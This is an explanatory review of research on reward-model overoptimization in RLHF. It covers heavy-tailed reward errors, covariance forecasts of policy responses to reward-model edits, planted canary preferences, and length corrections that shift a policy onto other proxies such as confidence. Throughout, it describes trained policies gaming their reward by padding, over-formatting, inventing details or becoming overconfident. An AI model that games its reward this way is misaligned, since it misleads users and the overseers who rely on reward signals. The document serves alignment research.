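Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent bell-curve noise of equal variance, half of each point gained in proxy reward is noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is a correlation that breaks down. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers so long that the rule no longer holds.

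In the two-cue example, optimization lowers quality only if the correlation between length and quality turns negative and length varies widely. With no correlation, quality still rises by $1/\beta$ because the scorer rewards it directly. The correlation could turn negative if responses reach a length limit and padding displaces content. With a correlation of −0.6 and length varying four times as much as quality, quality changes by $(1 - 1.2)/\beta = -0.2/\beta$.

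*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Smaller models extrapolated more from simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not eliminate the overoptimization.

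### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case where the KL penalty gives no protection. They write the reward as true value plus an error and ask how common extreme errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the threshold rises.

If the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 responses gains at least one point of average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of less than 0.001. Producing errors above a million once in a million responses gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00001. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by one point requires a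 KL divergence of at least 0.5.

Such a policy gets a high reward while nearly all its responses stay the same, so true value stays near its starting level. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore eliminate the benefit of training, but some other cause is needed to make the policy worse than it was at the start. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is unbounded, Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing $\beta$ can raise true value without limit.

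They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 chatbot outputs looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched for text that Starling would score unusually highly. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. They caution that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value, so their reassuring theorem may not apply. This matters because true value can fall even without heavy tails, as it does in the squared-cost example.

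### Forecasting 54 training runs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed reward models in known ways and checked whether the covariance formula predicted how policies would respond. They treat a reward model as a set of what they call "prices", where a feature's price is the average drop in score when they delete it from a response and keep everything else. A price is therefore a cue weight measured with counterfactual pairs.

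Suppose an edit to the reward model changes the reward of each response by $\Delta r$. The covariance forecast for the change in feature $k$ is

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa \operatorname{Cov}(f_k, \Delta r)$$

and the price forecast is

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa \sum_j \operatorname{Cov}(f_k, f_j)\, \Delta p_j$$

where $\Delta p_j$ is the change in the price of feature $j$. The multiplier $\kappa$ is $1/\beta$ if the policy reaches its optimum. Early in training, it is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, as in the Price equation. If an edit to the two-cue scorer raises its weight on length by 0.2, both forecasts give $0.2\kappa$ for length and $0.12\kappa$ for quality. They differ when an edit changes the reward in ways that the list of prices does not capture.

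The researchers began with six copies of the policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each already trained for 600 steps against the original reward model. They measured the reward model's weight on four features: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of outside resources. An average response already had about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers.

To change the reward model's weight on a feature, the researchers retrained the model on extra pairs, each containing a response and a copy with that feature deleted. If the original model scored a response with headers one point above the copy without them, the matching label was a 73% probability that the response with headers was better. Training on a label of 99.3% instead raised the weight on headers by about four points, and training on 5% lowered it by about four. The researchers also trained a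 placebo model on the same pairs, with labels that matched the original model's scores.

Four features with two reward levels each can form 16 combinations. The researchers used a *fractional factorial* design, which needs only eight of them to separate the effects of the four features. But this design can't distinguish an interaction between headers and lists from one between summaries and resource lists. The researchers trained each of six starting policies for 200 steps with each of the eight edited reward models and the placebo, for a total of 54 runs. Before training, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored them with all the reward models, and recorded both forecasts.

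The analysis excludes two of the eight edits under a rule set in advance, because 30% and 48% of the resulting responses hit the length limit. For the other six, 20 forecasts had the same direction for every starting policy, and both methods got all 20 right. The table shows how much of the change each forecast explained by the end of optimization.

| Feature | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
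|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| **All three** | **82%** | **50%** |

The forecast based on deletion tests was better for headers, and it failed overall mostly because of length. Deletion can't measure the weight of length, because nobody can remove length and keep the rest of a response. But a reward model that rewards headers more may also give higher rewards to the longer responses that contain them. This extra reward is part of $\Delta r$, so the covariance forecast includes it.

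These percentages are only partly predictions, because the researchers fixed the direction and relative size of each change in advance but fitted the multiplier $\kappa$ for each feature to the results. A harder test used three real replacements for the reward model, two trained from the same base model on more data and one built on Llama. With the multipliers from the earlier runs, the covariance forecast explained 66% of the change. When the researchers switched to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rescales rewards within each group of responses, the covariance forecast explained 75%, compared with 55% for prices.

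### Headers and lists together

Measured weights can also mislead because features interact. The researchers deleted headers and bold text, list markers, or all three from 18,537 responses. The table shows the average drop in score, in standard deviations, for the original reward model and for a "gold" reward averaged from two stronger models.

| Deleted | Drop in the original model's score | Drop in the gold reward |
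|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 0.174 | 0.313 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

The two separate drops in the original model's score add up to 0.202, but deleting both features costs 0.485. If $h$ is the part of the score that depends on both features being present, then

$$h = 0.174 + 0.028 - 0.485 = -0.283$$

The negative sign means that the features are substitutes. A response that keeps its lists loses little when it loses its headers.

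Deleting only headers lowers the gold reward more than the original model's (0.313 against 0.174), which would suggest that the original model gives headers too little weight. Deleting both features suggests instead that the original model gives formatting more than twice as much weight as the gold reward does. Some of this difference may come from the editing, because when the researchers removed all formatting, they also joined the lines of each list into a paragraph, which they did not do in the single deletions.

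The policies showed signs of the same interaction early in training. Raising the reward for lists reduced the number of headers, as one would expect if the reward model treats them as substitutes, even though the two tend to appear in the same responses. Raising the reward for headers increased the number of list markers, which is consistent with that tendency. Both side effects had faded by step 200.

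### When the ranking reversed

Developers usually care more about whether a new reward model will improve the responses than about the number of headers. Wang and colleagues therefore also forecast the gap between the original reward model's score and the gold reward. They call this gap *rent*, the economists' term for income gained without producing anything of value. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that policies learned to produce whatever their reward model rewarded but could not verify. The policies invented specific details under one reward model and deflected under another. The reward models failed to detect sycophancy but did not reward it, and it persisted without growing.

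The researchers forecast the gap with the same covariance formula, substituting the gap for a feature. They ranked the six edits by how much they predicted each would widen the gap, then compared this ranking with the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Training runs | Rank correlation, steps 20–30 | Rank correlation, steps 160–200 |
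|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Repeat with equalized reward spread | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Repeat with GRPO | 0.89 | −0.83 |

A developer who stopped after 30 steps to choose the best edit would have ranked the edits almost backwards. There were only six edits, but the reversal appeared for every starting policy and under both algorithms. The forecasts for headers, lists and length still held at step 200. Nearly all the late change in the gap came from the gold reward, and the researchers traced the rise to something other than the features they had measured.

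The three real replacements kept their order throughout. The gap narrowed with all of them, most with the Qwen model trained on the most data. One likely reason the order held is the size of the effects. The covariance with the gap was −0.033 for the Llama replacement and −0.065 for the best Qwen one. For the six artificial edits it ranged only from −0.009 to 0.009, so small changes later in training could easily reorder them.

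The researchers' explanation is that the gap widened most when the policy moved furthest from its starting point, which happened when the reward model rewarded headers less. By step 200, those policies had removed two to three times as many headers as the forecast implied. In a later experiment designed to test this, policies again moved further when the reward for headers was lowered than when it was raised. But the gold reward did not fall in step with the distance, so the explanation is incomplete.

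A forecast can also become inaccurate because the covariance changes. At step 400 of the later experiment, the researchers sampled new responses and recalculated the incentive to remove formatting. It had doubled since the start with $\beta = 0.02$ but reversed with $\beta = 0.005$, so the reward model meant to discourage formatting now encouraged it on the latter policies' responses. The researchers recommend repeating the measurement at a checkpoint during training.

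These runs all used a small policy, one main family of proxy reward models and features that simple rules can detect, so the 30-step horizon may not carry over to larger systems. The gold reward is also a proxy, though a better one. It came from two models in the Skywork-V2 series, and at least one model in that series has known biases.

### How much of a preference reaches the policy?

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) found that only 17% to 23% of a planted reward preference reached the policy. This appears to conflict with a forecast that explains 82% of what policies do.

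The researchers wanted to detect whether a company trains its models on documents that users upload. They put a distinctive marker in 1% of the documents and gave slightly better feedback to answers that responded to it with an odd pattern, such as a meaningless string of capital letters. When a document contained the marker, reward models trained on this feedback scored answers with the pattern 0.48 points higher on a question-answering task and 0.53 points higher on meeting summaries. After reinforcement learning, the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern by only 0.08 and 0.12, respectively. Dividing these increases by the reward increases gives 17% and 23%. The shift was still large enough to identify 67% of the question-answering models trained on the documents, with a false positive rate of 10%.

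The 82% and the 17% to 23% measure different things. Because Wang and colleagues fitted a multiplier to the results, their forecast would still have explained 82% of the change if every policy had moved half as far. Their policies did stop well short of the optimum. With $\beta = 0.005$, the multiplier should have been 200, but the fitted values were between 41 and 49. When they trained policies for longer after increasing the penalty on formatting, the response levelled off at about half of what the formula implies. They suspect that the training procedure limits how far the policy moves, as if $\beta$ were larger.

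That fitted multiplier is also about a fifth to a quarter of its theoretical value, but it resembles the 17% to 23% only by coincidence. Chen and colleagues divided a change in log-probability by a number of reward points, so their ratio is not a share of what the policy could have learned. At the optimum, an answer's lead of 0.48 points over other answers to the same prompt would raise its log-odds by $0.48/\beta$, or 12 with the $\beta$ of 0.04 that they used for GRPO. A shift of 0.08 is less than 1% of that. The ratio also depends on the units of the reward, since doubling both the reward scores and $\beta$ would halve the ratio but leave the best policy unchanged.

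The reward difference may overstate the policy's incentive to produce the odd pattern. It compares the same answer on two prompts, one with the marker and one without, whereas a policy learns from differences between answers to a single prompt. If a reward model gave every answer to a marked prompt an extra 0.2 points, the reward difference would grow by 0.2, but the policy's incentive would not change. Chen and colleagues balanced the average feedback for marked and unmarked documents, which should limit this problem.

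How often a feature appears also affects how much optimization changes it. Suppose an unusual phrase adds half a point to the reward but appears in only one response in a thousand. Its covariance with the reward is about 0.0005. A feature that adds the same half point but appears in half of the responses has a covariance of 0.125, 250 times as large. Because GRPO sampled only eight responses per prompt in this study, Chen and colleagues added an explicit instruction to produce the pattern so that it would appear often enough for the reward to have an effect. When they put the marker in only 0.1% of the training examples, its influence on the policy nearly vanished.

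## Does removing one proxy's weight remove the reliance?

When a reward model gives too much weight to length, developers can subtract that weight from its scores, then measure it again to confirm that it is gone. Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can pass this check and still make the trained policy worse, because the check and the training use different responses.

### A weight that depends on the test responses

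Their measure, *linear reliance*, is the set of coefficients in the best linear fit of the reward on a list of features. If $\Phi$ holds a response's feature values and $r$ is its reward, the coefficients are

$$g = \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,r]$$

where the averages run over the audit distribution. The result belongs to the reward model, the list of features and the test responses together, so changing any of them can change the weight.

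Suppose a reward rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 400 words and then stays flat. Three developers each measure the weight on length using responses spread evenly over a different range of lengths, then subtract the measured effect of length from every score.

| Test responses | Measured weight per 100 words | Corrected reward for 100 more words, below 400 | Corrected reward for 100 more words, above 400 |
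|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 400 words | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 400 to 800 words | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 100 to 800 words | 0.39 | +0.61 | −0.39 |

Each developer who repeats the measurement on the same responses will find a weight of zero. But the first correction makes the reward fall as responses grow beyond 400 words. An 800-word response now scores 4 points below an equally good 400-word one, so the reward model gives the shorter response a 98% chance of being preferred.

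The zero in the second row requires a regression with a constant term. The formula above has none, so it forces the line through the origin and gives about 0.64. Lamparth and colleagues also define a centred version, which gives zero here because it first subtracts each prompt's averages from the reward and the features.

In one simulation, changing only the average value of a feature in the audit responses moved its measured weight from 1.0 to −1.4. The correction based on the weight of 1.0 lowered the true value of the policy's responses, while the correction based on −1.4 raised it.

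### What a correction can do to a policy

The simplest correction replaces the reward $r$ with $r - g_i\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the unwanted feature and $g_i$ is its measured weight. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by comparing the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the corrected one, at the same $\beta$. They check whether the true value of the responses changed and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed.

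| True value | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

*Bias substitution* is their name for the two lower outcomes in the last column. They describe it as optimization pressure moving from one proxy to another, but the covariance forecast suggests a simpler account. For small changes, removing a weight of $g$ on length changes the average of another feature $f$ by

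$$-\frac{g\,\operatorname{Cov}(f, \text{length})}{\beta}$$

Suppose $g$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5. Removing the reward for length then raises confidence by 0.5, even though the reward for confidence has not changed, because confident answers tend to be shorter and the policy no longer gains from writing long ones. If the correlation were zero, confidence would not change, so optimization pressure removed from one proxy need not shift to another.

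However, some training algorithms do shift weight between features. If three independent features each add 1 point per standard deviation, the reward has a standard deviation of 1.73. Removing one feature lowers this to 1.41. An algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, then gives each remaining feature about 22% more weight. Ranking accuracy can't detect this increase because it doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

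### Why an audit can't identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true value of every audit response.

The proof keeps the reward model, correction and audit fixed and changes only the starting policy. Length, confidence and correctness each add 1 point per standard deviation to the reward, but only correctness has true value. The three features are unrelated in the audit responses, and the correction removes the weight on length. The results for four starting policies with $\beta = 1$ are as follows.

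| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every audit score is the same in all four rows because the audit contains no information about the starting policy. In the middle two rows, the published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls. The proof's definition counts a change in either direction as substitution, which is broader than the word's usual meaning, but reversing the sign, as this table does, doesn't affect the argument.

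A matching theorem shows that researchers can identify the outcome if they also measure true value and every listed unwanted feature on responses from two policies, one optimized before the correction and one after. This is true almost by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem specifies which responses to measure but doesn't provide a way to measure true value, which is usually the difficult part.

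The impossibility result also has an exception. If the audit responses come from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, researchers can reweight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what either optimized policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy often produces responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

Audit scores can still help predict how well a trained policy will perform. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who gave ten reward models different amounts of label noise and trained policies against them. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy quality under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) refines ranking accuracy by accounting for how much each ranking error would harm training. The refined scores usually predicted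 the trained models' performance better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a case in which two reward models with similar benchmark scores were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strong reward models that still reward invented details. They subtracted a penalty for each response's number of tokens, $n$:

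$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

They trained 12 policies, four random seeds for each $\lambda$ value of 0, 4 and 8, using GRPO for 600 steps with $\beta = 0.02$. They then gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection. For the open questions, each answer also included a stated probability that it was right.

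| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The larger penalty shortened responses as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but it made the policies less accurate and more confident on open questions. Their stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible.

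To explain the overconfidence, Lamparth and colleagues propose that longer answers often contain hedges and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. A length penalty further discourages hedging. But between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and falling accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase. The researchers did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence in these policies' responses, so the evidence for the side effects is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism.

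It also tests a stronger change than removing a weight. The researchers chose the penalties in advance instead of matching them to the reward model's measured reliance on length. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting 25 tokens lowers the penalty by 2 points, and the policies' responses became shorter than they were before training. A smaller penalty that only cancelled the existing preference for length might have done less harm.

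The size of the loss is uncertain too. The 95% interval for open-question accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%, and most results at $\lambda = 4$ were too close to tell apart from those without a penalty. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Sycophancy did not clearly change, although another of their analyses gave some reason to expect that it might. They compared 14,375 responses that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could favour endorsement. But in the training experiment they measured sycophancy by whether the policy changed its answer when a user questioned it, which doesn't show whether endorsement increased.

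### Retesting two length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models. Post-hoc calibration fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many prompts and subtracts that curve from the reward. The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, then removes it.

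Calibration lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. This figure pools responses to different prompts, but best-of-n sampling and policy training depend on differences between responses to the same prompt.

Pooling answers across questions can mislead. Suppose two answers to an easy question have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two answers to a harder question have 400 and 500 words and both score 4. Length doesn't affect the score within either question, but the pooled regression finds a weight of 0.9 per 100 words. Subtracting this length effect introduces a bias by making the longer answer to each question score 0.9 points below the shorter one.

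The researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt from a small Llama model and selected the one that each reward model scored highest. A judge then compared the responses selected with and without the correction, using a win rate adjusted for length, where 50% means the correction made no difference.

| Reward model | Within-prompt length correlation, original | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
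|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, the three Skywork models favoured shorter responses to the same prompt instead of longer ones. On school mathematics problems, calibration pushed the correlation with length the other way, and the accuracy of the answers picked by the RB2 model fell by 3.6 points.

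Removing the internal direction worked better overall, but the within-prompt correlation was still not enough to predict quality. The method brought the RB2 model's correlation almost to zero but also produced the lowest win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model had the largest correlation after calibration, yet its picks improved slightly.

Most of these differences are small, and the adjusted win rate doesn't fully remove the influence of length. In another study, this kind of win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when one model was told to write at different lengths. The researchers also left calibration at its default strength. The method's developers had reported gains of about 7 to 9.5 points from training policies on calibrated rewards, so the retest doesn't show that it usually fails.

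*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems with a reward that correlated with length, and varied how much of that correlation a correction removed. The policies followed whatever dependence on length remained, and the strength of the correction determined the direction of that dependence. Part of the original correlation was legitimate, since long responses in the training data were less often correct.

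### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish that a correction succeeded by their definition. In five papers, the true value of the policy's responses appeared to fall in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes only from the retest above. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the true value of the policy's responses.

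In one of the five, Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that longer responses were not preferred more often. On open questions, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On dialogues, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, yet the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) provides the more usual kind of evidence. It reports a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length on RM-Bench, the lowest of the methods it compares. It also tests the trained policies on standard benchmarks and measures their response lengths. These results are useful, but a policy could do well on all of these tests while becoming overconfident. None of the 30 papers measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

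The survey shows that the evidence is incomplete, not that most corrections fail. Its standard for success is also very strict. Any feature that correlates with length within prompts will probably change when length does, so few corrections will leave every other unwanted feature unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues allow for measurement noise, but testing more features produces more false alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. The size of each change and its effect on true value are more informative than whether any change occurred.

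### Features nobody listed

Even the stricter evaluation covers only a fixed list of features. If the list contains length, sycophancy and confidence, it can show at most that the correction did not shift the policy towards sycophancy or confidence. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly criticizes existing methods because they usually require developers to know the spurious features in advance or do not keep checking as optimization continues. It proposes monitoring the reward model's internal representation during training instead.

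Correcting several features at once reduces the number of proxies left for the policy to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) edits the final layer of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. Removing a whole group of directions associated with reward hacking worked better than removing only the stylistic ones or those for a single category. But these results come from reward-model benchmarks, so they don't show how a policy trained on the edited rewards would behave. The same limit applies when researchers retrain a reward model on counterfactual pairs and then test only that model.

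The list also has to separate unwanted features from valuable ones, and length can be both. Under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, a feature is valuable if it helps predict true value once the other features are known, so a harmful increase in such a feature would not count as substitution. They also compare only averages, so their test would show no change if confidence rose on hard questions and fell by the same amount on easy ones.

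When a correction lowers true value, applying only part of it can help explain why. If subtracting half the measured weight improves the policy but subtracting all of it makes the policy worse, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the feature may have carried real information. Lamparth and colleagues did not run this test on the published corrections, so they could not tell which explanation applied.

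All of this takes more compute than an audit. The researchers recommend testing each correction on at least two starting policies from different model families. Training two policies with and without the correction, using four seeds for each version, would take 16 runs for one correction strength. Best-of-n sampling takes much less compute because the same responses can be rescored with every version of the reward model. The researchers' own retest needed about 33,000 responses for the open-ended requests. However, best-of-n sampling can only select from what the starting policy already writes, so it may miss habits that develop over a long training run.
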